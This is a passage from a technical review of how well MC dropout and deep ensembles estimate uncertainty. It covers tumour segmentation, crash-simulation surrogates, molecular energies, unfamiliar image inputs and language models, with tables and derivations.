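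An outline counted as an error if its Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct outline from 0 to 1, was 0.70 or lower. The AUC in the table is the probability that a case with an error has higher uncertainty than a case without one.

| Task | Cases with an error | AUC, entropy from dropout | AUC, mutual information from dropout | AUC, entropy from five-network ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
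| IDH mutation | 18% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 1p/19q co-deletion | 10% | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Tumour grade | 29% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Tumour outline | 17% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

A hospital could accept the network's most certain answers and refer the rest. The study calculated the error rate among the accepted cases for every possible cut-off and averaged the results. With predictive entropy from dropout, this average was 10% for IDH mutation, 3% for co-deletion and 12% for grade. Accepting cases at random would give 18%, 10% and 29%. The estimates are imprecise because there were so few cases, with a 95% interval for IDH mutation of 5% to 15%.

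The network's 90% accuracy on co-deletion is barely better than always answering "intact", which would have been right 89% of the time because 205 of the 230 test tumours with a known status had no co-deletion. Its published accuracy figures imply that it found only about 3 of the 25 co-deletions. Nearly all its errors were therefore missed co-deletions, and the high AUC means these tended to be among its less certain answers. Referring uncertain cases would be valuable here because the network does so poorly on co-deleted tumours.

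The study also tested an ensemble of five independently trained networks, with and without dropout passes through all five. No method was consistently best at finding errors, and many of the confidence intervals overlapped. The ensemble produced fewer poor outlines than dropout did (13% compared with 17%), so it improved the outlines more than the ability to pick out the bad ones. In the three classification tasks, the ensemble's mutual information was slightly worse than dropout's at finding errors, with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.66.

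Among these studies, uncertainty tracked error best for the tumour outlines. The average entropy inside the predicted tumour had a Pearson correlation of −0.83 with the Dice score, so more uncertain outlines tended to be worse. The correlation was only 0.02 when entropy was averaged over the whole brain. The paper's explanation is that most of the brain is confidently predicted background, which dilutes the signal. Tumour size may also matter, because a large tumour has a longer uncertain edge but often a higher Dice score.

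Mutual information is close enough to variance for its AUC of 0.95 to be relevant here. When the passes differ only slightly and there are two classes, a second-order approximation gives, in natural-log units,

$$I \approx \frac{v}{2m(1-m)}$$

Mutual information is then half the ratio of the variance $v$ to its upper bound. So disagreement between passes can be a good guide to poor outlines, at least when averaged over the predicted tumour. The dropout rate and the averaging method were both chosen using results on the same test cases, so the figures may be slightly too favourable.

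Both tumour studies used networks based on the U-Net with similar dropout rates, but Saumya B's aim was to identify wrong pixels, while the glioma study's was to identify patients with poor outlines. The second task is easier because each outline averages over many pixels.

### A crash simulation where dropout covered more than an ensemble

In regression, the mean does not limit the variance, and the size of the variance matters as well as how it ranks predictions. Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, compared the accuracy and coverage of MC dropout with those of a ten-network ensemble. The networks learned to imitate a physics simulation of a steel bumper beam hitting a barrier. Chavare ran the simulation 90 times with different thicknesses for the beam's two parts, then trained the networks on 85 runs and tested them on the other five.

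The dropout network used Concrete Dropout, which learns the dropout rates during training, and made 50 passes. The ensemble's networks had the same design without dropout. For one point on the front of the beam, Chavare compared the simulated displacement at 101 moments with a band of two standard deviations on either side of the predictive mean. A well-calibrated band should contain about 95% of the true values. The bands used only the spread of the predictions, which is reasonable here because the simulation has no measurement noise.

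| Test run | Error of dropout network | Coverage, dropout | Band width, dropout | Coverage, ensemble | Band width, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.8% | 100% | 14.5 mm | 5% | 2.4 mm |
| 37 | 3.4% | 100% | 14.3 mm | 6% | 3.7 mm |
| 5 | 4.9% | 100% | 12.6 mm | 67% | 11.1 mm |
| 33 | 5.0% | 100% | 14.1 mm | 67% | 11.1 mm |
| 83 | 5.5% | 100% | 15.3 mm | 65% | 10.0 mm |

The ensemble's networks had a lower average error than dropout (2.9% compared with 4.5%), but their bands contained the true displacement only 42% of the time. Nine of the ten networks made nearly the same error, so the spread of their predictions did not reflect it. The tenth trained badly and its predictions differed from the others'. Chavare attributes the wider bands on three of the runs to this network.

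Chavare concludes that MC dropout with learned rates was well calibrated, and questions whether deep ensembles are the best default, as is usually assumed, for smooth problems with few inputs. The result is a clear counterexample to the idea that ensembles always give better uncertainty estimates, but it supports little beyond that. Errors at neighbouring moments are nearly the same, so the 505 comparisons amount to little more than five independent tests. If each curve had only an 80% chance of staying inside its band throughout, all five would still do so about a third of the time.

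Full coverage also shows only that the bands were wide enough. The Spearman correlation between the dropout bands' width and the error was 0.2, which, with only five runs, is almost no evidence that the width tracked the error. Bands of equal width for every run might have done as well.

The method has a hyperparameter (a setting that the user must choose), although Chavare describes it as having none. The training loss includes a term that pushes the dropout rates towards 0.5, and Chavare fixed the term's weight at 0.001. With this weight, the rates all started at 0.10 and ended between 0.08 and 0.14. A different weight would probably have led to different rates and a different band width. A fairer comparison would rescale both methods' bands on held-out simulations before measuring coverage.

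Chavare gives a range of 1.4 to 2.6 mm for one of the parts, but lists thicknesses of 2.62 to 2.79 mm for runs 5, 33 and 83. If both are right, these three designs were slightly outside the training range. The ensemble's bands were much wider on these runs than on the others, while the dropout bands were about the same width.

### Molecules and atoms

Chemists have tested these methods for years because an unreliable prediction can waste an expensive experiment. In *Uncertainty Quantification using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, Hirschfeld, Swanson and colleagues (2020) compared dropout at rates of 10% and 20% with ensembles, learned noise variances and the distance to the nearest training molecules. On some of the five datasets (four public and one synthetic), every method ranked errors poorly. Hirschfeld and colleagues could not identify any property of a dataset that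 predicted how well the methods would rank its errors, so the only way to find out was trial and error.

Chemical datasets often give no separate estimate of measurement noise. *POINT²* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of ten polymer properties, with between 407 and 6,436 training examples each, and includes networks with dropout. It considers only epistemic uncertainty because the data had no repeated measurements or other information about noise. On such data, a large error with a small spread could mean that the model is overconfident or that the measurement was bad.

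Calculated energies don't have this problem, because the same calculation on the same arrangement of atoms always gives the same answer. Tolloso and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks on 5,000 accurate but slow calculations. On two test sets that resembled the training data, the Spearman correlation between the ensemble's spread and the squared error was 0.34 and 0.26. When the networks were first trained on 50,000 faster, less accurate calculations, the correlations rose to 0.49 and 0.45. They were slightly higher, at 0.50 and 0.46, for the predictive variance, which includes a learned noise variance. The scale of the predictive variance was also roughly right on these test sets, and where it was off, it was usually a little too large.

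A correlation of 0.5 may be close to the best possible. In the earlier example with true standard deviations of 1 and 3, the maximum was about 0.51. We can't tell how far these ensembles are from their maximum without knowing how much the typical error really differs between arrangements.

After the extra training, the learned noise variance alone had correlations of 0.46 and 0.42 with the errors, although the energies contain no noise. The model had evidently learned which arrangements are difficult to predict, which is one more reason not to take the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" literally.

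These results come from ensembles, so they don't show how well dropout would do on the same task. Tolloso and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which Tan and colleagues compared methods for similar models. No method was best on every dataset and measure, though ensembles remained strong.

### What separates the good cases from the bad?

Some of these studies varied only one factor, such as the dropout rate or the random changes to the training images. But the studies differ from one another in task, data, network and measure of error, so any explanation of why uncertainty tracked error better in one than in another is partly inference.

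Whether a task is regression or classification is a poor guide to how well the variance tracks errors. The $m(1-m)$ bound puts variance at a disadvantage in classification, but the best result came from classifying glioma pixels, and regression produced correlations as low as 0.26 for atomic energies.

The number of outputs averaged into each error seems to matter more. Uncertainty tracked error best when each error was an average over many outputs, such as the 121 labels of a protein or all the pixels in a tumour outline. Averaging removes much of the random variation in the errors but keeps the differences in difficulty between cases. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 3, averaging 100 independent absolute errors per case would raise the correlation with perfect estimates from 0.51 to 0.99. The gain would be smaller on real tasks because errors within one case are not independent.

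The variance can track errors without averaging if cases differ enough in difficulty. In Gallant and Wilson's river forecasts, the spread of an ensemble was a good guide to which single predictions had larger errors, probably because high flows are much harder to predict than low ones.

The spread leaves out noise, so how well it tracks errors also depends on the balance between noise and ignorance. In the glioma network's three classification tasks, most of the predictive entropy was aleatoric (from noise), and mutual information found errors less well than entropy did. For the same network's outlines, most of the entropy was epistemic (from ignorance), and the two measures did equally well. This fits the idea that the spread works best when ignorance causes most of the errors, although the outlines also benefited from averaging.

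The spread can be unreliable even without noise. Neither the atomic energies nor the crash simulation had any, but the spread was only a moderate guide to the errors in the atomic energies, and the ensemble's spread was far too small in the crash simulation.

The dropout rate probably affects the size of the variances more than their ranking. In the last-layer formula, changing the rate rescales every spread by the same factor, so coverage can change a great deal while the ranking stays the same. In practice, retraining at a new rate also changes the weights, so the ranking may change somewhat.

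The glioma results partly support this. At dropout rates from 0.2 to 0.6, the correlation between the Dice score and the entropy inside the predicted tumour stayed strong. At the higher rates, it weakened when the study included the area around the tumour, and the outlines became worse. Saumya B used only a rate of 0.3, so that study can't show whether tuning would have helped. If the variance ranks errors poorly, the evidence so far suggests that comparing it with entropy or averaging it over a more relevant region is more likely to help than changing the dropout rate, and neither step requires retraining.

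## Do the estimates rise on unfamiliar inputs?

Uncertainty estimates matter most on inputs unlike the training data, because errors there can be much larger than any that users have measured. If the spread across passes measures uncertainty due to limited training data, it should grow on such inputs. It does in some experiments but stays flat in others.

### Carbon dioxide and a rotated digit

Early evidence suggested that the estimates do rise on unfamiliar inputs. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks with four or five hidden layers on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa, Hawaii, and then ran them on later dates. None of the networks continued the yearly cycle. At a point far beyond the data, a ReLU network with dropout off gave a clearly wrong value with no indication of uncertainty. With 1,000 stochastic passes, the mean was still wrong, but the spread of the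 predictions had grown, much as it did for a Gaussian process fitted to the same data.

The spread did not keep growing in networks with tanh units, which squash every value to between −1 and 1. Gal and Ghahramani drew the band showing this spread at eight standard deviations instead of two to make it easy to see. They attribute the difference to the Gaussian processes that the two kinds of network approximate.

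The last-layer spread formula gives a more direct explanation. It multiplies each unit's value by its weight, squares the result, and sums over the units. Far from the data, the values of active ReLU units grow in proportion to the distance, so the standard deviation across passes does too. Tanh values cannot exceed 1, so the spread has a ceiling. Both behaviours come from the type of unit, which the user chose, and an untrained ReLU network with random weights would show the same growth. The growing spread is a useful warning far from the data, but it is weak evidence that the network has learned where its data end.

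In the rotated-digit example described earlier, the network had dropout only before its last layer. Its passes disagreed most around the middle of the rotation, where the ranges of the raw scores for different digits overlapped. At that point, the 1 lies between familiar classes, so the example shows that the passes can reveal ambiguity between known digits, but an input that belongs to no known class is a harder test.

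### A gap in the data

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested whether the spread of predictions rises in a gap in the training data. Their training sets had 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a sine wave added to a random quadratic curve, with inputs between −1.3 and 1.3 but none between −0.5 and 0.5. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a dropout rate of 0.15. For comparison, they fitted a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled with Markov chain Monte Carlo.

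Both Bayesian models had narrow bands near the data and wide ones in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout band had nearly the same width everywhere, at all three training set sizes. When Djupskås and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.05 to 0.2, the dropout band widened, but its width was still nearly uniform.

A two-dimensional version gave the same result. The true surface had ripples inside a circle, and the training data came only from outside it. The dropout network made large errors inside the circle, but its variance there was the same as elsewhere. An uncertainty band of constant width can still contain the true values if it is wide enough, but users can't tell from it which regions to trust less.

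Networks trained from different random seeds gave curves that differed most where there were no data. Combining their predictions therefore produced a band that widened in the gap, unlike the band produced by the masks. This band resembled those of the Bayesian models, especially when the networks had no dropout.

These were small networks on simple functions, all with the same dropout rate. Djupskås and colleagues say that more experiments are needed before anyone rejects the method outright. Their results need not conflict with the carbon dioxide experiment, because the test inputs extended only a short way past the data, where ReLU values can grow only a little.

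### Why one hidden layer cannot show a bulge

For the simplest networks, the missing bulge is a mathematical certainty. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved it for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, with dropout on that layer but not on the inputs. Writing out the unit values in the last-layer formula gives

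$$s^2(x) = \frac{r}{1-r}\sum_k w_k^2\,\max(0,\;u_k\cdot x+v_k)^2$$

where $r$ is the dropout rate, $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the incoming weights and bias of unit $k$, and $w_k$ is its outgoing weight. Along any line through the input space, each term is zero on one side of a threshold and a rising parabola on the other, or else constant. Such a function is convex, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Adding convex functions, each multiplied by a positive number, gives another convex function. For any point between two inputs $a$ and $b$, therefore,

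$$s^2\big(\alpha a+(1-\alpha)b\big) \;\le\; \alpha\,s^2(a)+(1-\alpha)\,s^2(b), \qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

The right side is an average of the spreads at $a$ and $b$, so if the spread is 0.01 at two groups of data, it cannot exceed 0.01 anywhere on the line between them.

The predictive variance can be smallest in a gap between groups of training data. For example, a network with two hidden units, $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$, outgoing weights of 1 and a dropout rate of 0.5 has a predictive variance of $x^2$. If the training data lie around −1 and 1, the variance is about 1 at the data and 0 halfway between them.

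Better training cannot help, because the result holds for every choice of weights. Foong and colleagues confirmed this by training a 50-unit network directly to reproduce a target variance with a bulge in the middle. The closest fit was a convex curve that was almost flat.

The exact posterior for a straight-line fit also has a convex variance, so convexity is not always a fault. Foong and colleagues therefore checked what exact inference would give for the network itself, using two clusters of points in two dimensions. A long Markov chain Monte Carlo run and a Gaussian process that describes very wide networks agreed almost perfectly, and both were much less certain between the clusters than at them. MC dropout was as confident between the clusters as at them, so the approximation had lost the extra uncertainty that exact inference gives there.

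Dropout does not capture the correlation between weights. Suppose two units both have a value of 1 at a training input, but at a second input one has a value of 1 and the other 0. If their outgoing weights vary independently, each with a variance of 1, the output has a variance of 2 at the training input and 1 at the second input. If one weight always rises by as much as the other falls, the variances are 0 and 1. A posterior should show this second pattern, since the data fix the sum of the weights but not each weight separately. Dropout masks cannot produce it in the last layer because they switch units off independently.

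The proof depends on the type of unit. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, reached the same conclusion from second derivatives. Their condition for a convex variance is that $\phi\phi''+\phi'^2$ is never negative, where $\phi$ is the activation function. ReLU meets this condition, but tanh does not. For tanh, the expression equals $(1-t^2)(1-3t^2)$ with $t=\tanh(a)$, which is negative when $|t|$ exceeds about 0.58. Two tanh units that are each zero at a different cluster and close to ±1 elsewhere would give twice as much variance in the gap as at either cluster, although training is not guaranteed to find such weights.

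In their workshop paper, Foong and colleagues also explain why the standard regression benchmark had not exposed the problem. The benchmark draws its test cases at random from the whole dataset, so few of them fall in a gap. They propose "gap splits", made by sorting the data by one input, training on the outer two thirds and testing on the middle third. On the gap splits of the Energy and Naval datasets, an ordinary network and one with an independent Gaussian for each weight had log-likelihoods dozens or hundreds of units worse than those of a method that models correlated weights. The independent Gaussians had been among the best methods on the random splits. The paper did not test dropout on the gap splits, but dropout's masks are also independent.

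### What depth changes

Adding a second hidden layer removes the limit in principle. Foong and colleagues proved that a wide enough ReLU network with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous mean and any continuous variance at once, as closely as desired, over a bounded range of inputs and at any dropout rate strictly between 0 and 1.

To see how a bulge becomes possible, suppose dropout acts only on the last hidden layer. A unit in the second layer can compute almost any function of the input, including one that is 1 in the gap and 0 at the data. If two units compute this function and have outgoing weights of 1 and −1, their contributions cancel in the mean, but the spread adds the squares of their contributions. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the two units therefore add 2 to the spread in the gap and nothing at the data.

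The theorem fails at any network depth if dropout also acts on the inputs. With a single input feature, a pass that drops it returns the same output whatever the feature's value. If two inputs have very different correct answers, such passes must be wrong about at least one of them, so the spread cannot be small at both.

Training may not find a good solution even when one exists. Foong and colleagues took 300 points along the line between their two clusters and divided the standard deviation from the matching Gaussian process by that from dropout. Dropout's standard deviation was often about ten times too small between the clusters and somewhat too large at them. Adding layers did not help. In a further test, they started variational training from weights that already gave a bulge of the right shape, and training removed it.

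With dropout, this is probably because the loss includes the spread of the predictions only at the training inputs, where it counts as an error. No term in the loss rewards a large spread where there are no data, and weight decay penalizes the weights of the units that would produce it.

This affects active learning. The Naval dataset describes a ship's propulsion system with 14 measurements, and its points form clusters. Foong and colleagues began with five random training examples and added 50 more, each time choosing the example with the highest variance. The table gives the final test RMSE, averaged over 20 runs. Always predicting the average would give an RMSE of about 1.

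| Hidden layers | Gaussian process, chosen examples | Gaussian process, random examples | MC dropout, chosen examples | MC dropout, random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Choosing points by variance cut the error of the Gaussian process by at least two thirds. For the dropout network with one hidden layer, it did three times worse than random choice, and for deeper networks it made little difference. The one-layer network kept selecting points from clusters it had already sampled heavily, because its variance there did not fall, and it missed other clusters altogether. Osband's objection that the spread at a fixed dropout rate does not shrink with more data predicts this.

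### Classes the network has never seen

A classifier cannot be right about an image that belongs to none of its classes, so it should spread its probability widely, which gives a high predictive entropy. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared the entropy of MC dropout at a rate of 0.1 with that of deep ensembles. They trained networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST and tested them on NotMNIST, which contains images of letters. Both methods correctly had low entropy on digits. On letters, the entropy of the ensembles rose quickly with the number of networks, while dropout still had a cluster of images with an entropy near zero. The pattern was similar for networks trained on photographs of house numbers and tested on photographs of animals and vehicles.

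They then mixed digits and letters and kept only the predictions above a chosen confidence. Even at high thresholds, many of the dropout predictions they kept were wrong, and the ensembles did much better. A new class can still look familiar, and the ensembles agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger comparison in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They damaged the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five strengths. The table gives medians over these 80 versions. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. MC dropout used 128 passes and the ensembles had ten networks.

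| Method | NLL, CIFAR-10 | Calibration error, CIFAR-10 | NLL, ImageNet | Calibration error, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1.12 | 0.127 | 2.91 | 0.102 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.87 | 0.049 | 2.84 | 0.072 |
| Dropout before the last layer only | 1.09 | 0.136 | 2.86 | 0.071 |
| MC dropout | 0.77 | 0.034 | 3.05 | 0.043 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.65 | 0.037 | 2.45 | 0.032 |

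On CIFAR-10, dropout achieved most of the ensemble's improvement over a single network. On ImageNet, it was better calibrated than the single network but had a worse NLL, probably because it was less accurate. Ovadia and colleagues did not tune the settings on ImageNet, so a better dropout rate might have narrowed the gap. Applying dropout only before the last layer takes the least compute, but it hardly improved on a single network.

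Every method's uncertainty became less reliable as image damage increased. Temperature scaling gave good calibration on undamaged images but lost much of it on damaged ones. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve calibration on moderately or badly damaged images, so the ensemble's lead did not come from its size alone.

The ranking did not always hold. On a dataset of online advertisements, Ovadia and colleagues replaced a growing share of the categorical features with random values. When they replaced more than 60%, dropout had a better Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) than the ensemble. Ensembles did best in a test that mixed DNA from 10 known classes of bacteria with DNA from 60 unknown ones, but fewer than 65% of their predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct.

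### Nearly equal accuracy, different confidence

A more recent study, *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026), separates confidence from accuracy more cleanly. It compares four methods on ResNet-18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. These include MC dropout, with four passes at a dropout rate of 0.1, and two kinds of ensemble, with four members each. In BatchEnsemble, one of the two ensembles, all members share one set of weights, and each member rescales it with a few numbers of its own. The methods were tested on ordinary images, images with the heaviest level of damage, and house numbers from the SVHN dataset, which fit none of the ten classes.

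| | Single network | MC dropout | Deep ensemble | BatchEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images: accuracy | 94.1% | 93.6% | 95.2% | 93.8% |
| Ordinary images: NLL | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Ordinary images: predictive entropy | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary images: mutual information | – | 0.022 | 0.037 | 0.002 |
| Damaged images: accuracy | 55.8% | 57.8% | 57.5% | 54.7% |
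| Damaged images: NLL | 2.55 | 2.05 | 1.68 | 2.36 |
| Damaged images: predictive entropy | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Damaged images: mutual information | – | 0.088 | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| House numbers: predictive entropy | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| House numbers: mutual information | – | 0.122 | 0.277 | 0.010 |

Disagreement between dropout passes rose on unfamiliar images. Mutual information, which measures this disagreement, was four times as high on damaged images as on ordinary ones, and more than five times as high on house numbers. The ensemble's mutual information started higher and rose by somewhat larger factors.

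But the rise was far too small. If a model's probabilities are calibrated, its average NLL equals its average predictive entropy. The ensemble came close on ordinary images, with an NLL of 0.15 and an entropy of 0.14. On damaged images, its NLL was nearly three times its entropy, and dropout's NLL was four to five times its entropy. Dropout and the ensemble were almost equally accurate on damaged images, so the 0.37 gap between their NLLs comes mainly from dropout's greater overconfidence.

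The rise didn't help to pick out individual house numbers either. Zamyatin and colleagues set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images. The single network and dropout then each accepted 32% of the house numbers, and the ensemble accepted 20%. Average uncertainty can rise on new data because confidence falls a little on all images, including familiar ones, and that doesn't separate the two groups. This test measured confidence by the highest mean probability, so mutual information might have done better.

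Two details of the set-up may have worsened dropout's results. With only four passes, the NLL is too high on average. Zamyatin and colleagues also describe training the network without dropout and adding the masks only at test time. Gal and Ghahramani's argument requires dropout in training as well, so this is not quite the method they proposed. Ovadia and colleagues used dropout in training and many more passes, and the ensemble still did better on damaged images.

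### Why independent training disagrees more

Training starts from random weights and lowers the loss until it settles on a solution. A large network has many solutions that fit the training data about equally well. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, examined whether these solutions differ by counting the test images on which two networks chose different classes. They compared predictions because comparing weights is not enough: swapping two hidden units changes the weights without changing the function.

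Networks trained from different random starts often disagreed. Networks sampled around one solution, whether by dropout or by adding random noise to the weights, made predictions similar to those of the network they came from. Sampling more widely increased disagreement but reduced accuracy more than independent training did. The advantage of independent training was larger for harder datasets and more powerful networks.

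On house numbers, Fort and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.384 between independently trained networks and between 0.034 and 0.155 for four ways of sampling within one training run. None of the four was dropout, but Zamyatin and colleagues found a similar gap, with mutual information of 0.277 for the ensemble and 0.122 for dropout.

Many different functions fit the data, and dropout samples only those close to one of them. Gillis and Trappenberg use the common picture of solutions as separate valleys with high barriers between them, and conclude that methods confined to one valley systematically underestimate epistemic uncertainty. The barriers exist along a straight line between two solutions, but Fort and colleagues point out that curved paths of low loss connect every pair that researchers have examined. Predictions change along these paths even though the loss hardly does, so uncertainty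 depends on how much the functions differ, even where no barrier separates them. Harris and colleagues present the link between dropout and a single solution as a hypothesis, which is fair because nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large network to check it.

Independent training doesn't guarantee enough disagreement either. If two classifiers each label 90% of images correctly across ten classes, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on about 19% of the images. Fort and colleagues found that real networks disagree less than unrelated errors would produce, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

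### What an ensemble costs

The extra resources an ensemble needs are mostly training time and storage. Zamyatin and colleagues took 15 minutes to train and evaluate one network, 18 for MC dropout and 75 for an ensemble of four separate networks. The ensemble had 44.7 million weights, compared with 11.2 million for one network. BatchEnsemble avoided the extra storage but still took 61 minutes, and its members were nearly identical.

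At prediction time, an ensemble can need less compute than dropout. Five networks take five passes per input, while Ovadia and colleagues used 128 for dropout on images. They found that five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles. For a model that will make millions of predictions, training the extra networks may take less compute than running the extra dropout passes.

Fort and colleagues combined the two methods by sampling around each member of an ensemble and averaging all the predictions. This improved on the ensemble alone for both ordinary and corrupted images, although most of the gain came from the independent networks.

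## Do these measures work for language models?

A language model is a classifier that reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If the program picks tokens at random, the answers vary even though the weights are fixed. A user can therefore repeat either the network's pass over the same text or the generation of the text.

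### Sampling the weights or sampling the text

Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, distinguish methods that resample a model's weights from methods that resample its output. Dropout passes and ensembles resample the weights. Resampling the output means asking one fixed network the same question several times.

Suppose a model asked to name a month gives each of the twelve a probability of 1/12. Its answers vary as much as possible, yet retrained copies of the model might all agree on those probabilities. Now suppose the model is asked for an obscure poet's year of birth. It gives 1912 a probability of 0.99 and 1921 a probability of 0.01, while a copy trained from a different random start gives the reverse. The entropy of each model's answers is only 0.08 bits. With the two models weighted equally, the mutual information between the answer and the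 model that gave it is 0.92 bits, but this disagreement can't be detected by sampling repeatedly from only one of them.

Sampled text can still reveal a model's ignorance. In training, a model gets a lower NLL if it spreads its probability over several continuations when the text so far does not settle what comes next. A model that never learned a poet's birth year may therefore give small probabilities to many years, and its sampled answers will differ. But sampled answers also differ when a question has many good answers, so variation alone does not show that the model is ignorant.

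In most programs, the user also controls how much the text varies by setting a temperature for sampling, much as the dropout rate controls the spread. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06, so the answers agree more often even though the model has not changed.

### Dropout in transformers

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks whose attention layers pass information between tokens and whose feed-forward layers process each token separately. In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) tested dropout passes on 19 transformers, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The models had about 4 million to 355 million weights, which is very small by current standards.

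Caiado and Hahsler fine-tuned each model on 800 true-or-false examples. Half were about facts in Wikipedia passages, which they call memory, and half were about how everyday scenes were likely to continue, which they call reasoning. They then ran 100 passes over 200 test examples, with dropout rates of 0.1 or 0.6 in the attention and feed-forward layers.

With a dropout rate of 0.1 throughout, 10 of the 19 models (53%) were less accurate than with dropout off. Caiado and Hahsler describe this as severe degradation in 53% of models, but that figure includes every model that lost any accuracy. The five largest losses ranged from 4.4 to 23.8 percentage points. Average accuracy over all 19 models fell by only 1.4 points, so the other 14 must have gained about two points on average with dropout on.

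In the two worst cases, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. A RoBERTa model already specialised in answering questions fell from 73.5% to 49.7%, and ALBERT fell from 64.0% to 48.9%. Their accuracy varied between passes with standard deviations of 3.1 and 3.4 points, close to the 3.5 expected from guessing on 200 questions. It is surprising that a dropout rate of 0.1 would have this effect, since transformers are commonly trained with that rate. A failed fine-tuning run could produce the same pattern, if each dropout setting had its own run.

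Caiado and Hahsler also scored each of the 100 passes separately and averaged the accuracies, whereas MC dropout averages the predictions first. If 70% of passes get a question right, their method gives an accuracy of 70% on it, but the averaged prediction may well be correct. They did not compare the spread with the errors, so their test measures how much dropout lowers accuracy, but not whether the spread is a useful warning.

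With both dropout rates at 0.6, memory accuracy fell from 79% to 53%, while reasoning accuracy stayed near 50%. Caiado and Hahsler suggest that reasoning withstands dropout better. A simpler explanation is that the models had never learned the reasoning task and were already scoring about 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing between two equally common answers.

*UAT-LITE* (Hossain, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results. It also used BERT-type classifiers, but fed the randomness back into the network. The method measures how much each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, varies between dropout passes. By default, it multiplies all of that token's attention scores by a factor that shrinks as the variation grows. Over three language tasks, the average calibration error fell from 0.107 to 0.096, and the method beat ordinary MC dropout. The paper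 reports an average improvement of about 20%, although the two averages differ by only 10%.

It is less clear that the improvement comes from knowing which tokens the model is unsure of. Dropout at a rate of 0.1 gives each number in an embedding a standard deviation of one third of its size, so the variation reflects the size of the numbers, not how often the token occurred in training. Hossain and colleagues treat this variation as a proxy and ran separate checks for this problem. Shrinking a token's attention scores also has an effect of its own, because it makes the token draw more evenly on the rest of the text, as a temperature above 1 would. Ordinary temperature scaling, which needs a single pass, still gave the lowest calibration error on data like the training data.

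Neither study covers the large models that people use now. Developers usually train these models without dropout, as Liu and colleagues noted, so Gal and Ghahramani's argument does not apply to dropout masks that a user adds after training.

### Sampling a small part of the weights

Sampling only an adapter takes less compute than sampling all the weights of a large model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added during fine-tuning, while the original weights stay frozen. The usual type, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has about 66,000 numbers to learn instead of 16.8 million.

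*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods that vary only the adapter's weights. Laplace-LoRA fits a Gaussian approximation to the posterior of these weights after fine-tuning, while BLoB learns such a distribution during fine-tuning. A third method trains several adapters separately and treats them as an ensemble. But all of these methods share the frozen weights, so a factual error learned in the original training can persist in every sample.

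### Negative log-likelihood without a true answer

When someone asks a language model a question, there is usually no true answer at hand to score it against. Many methods therefore compute the NLL of the model's own answer and read a high value as a sign of uncertainty. For an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens to a question $x$, it is

$$\mathrm{NLL}(y \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

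Unlike the NLL in earlier sections, this score is not proper, so it is not trustworthy in the same way. The earlier NLL is proper because the outcome comes from the world and the forecaster cannot influence it, whereas here the model supplies both the forecast and the outcome. If the model samples its answers, its expected NLL is the entropy of its own distribution, which any model can reduce to zero by always giving the same answer. For example, a model that is certain that the capital of Australia is Sydney gets a perfect score despite being wrong.

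The sum also grows with length. A three-token answer in which each token has a probability of 0.9 has an NLL of 0.32. A 100-token answer in which each token has a probability of 0.99 has an NLL of 1.01, so it looks less certain although every step was more certain. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the tokens before undoing the logarithm:

$$\mathrm{perplexity} = \exp\left(\frac{\mathrm{NLL}(y \mid x)}{L}\right)$$

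The short answer has a perplexity of 1.11 and the long one 1.01. But averaging can hide the model's uncertainty about the one token that matters. If the model gave a date in the long answer a probability of only 0.05, that answer's perplexity would rise to just 1.04, still below that of the short answer.

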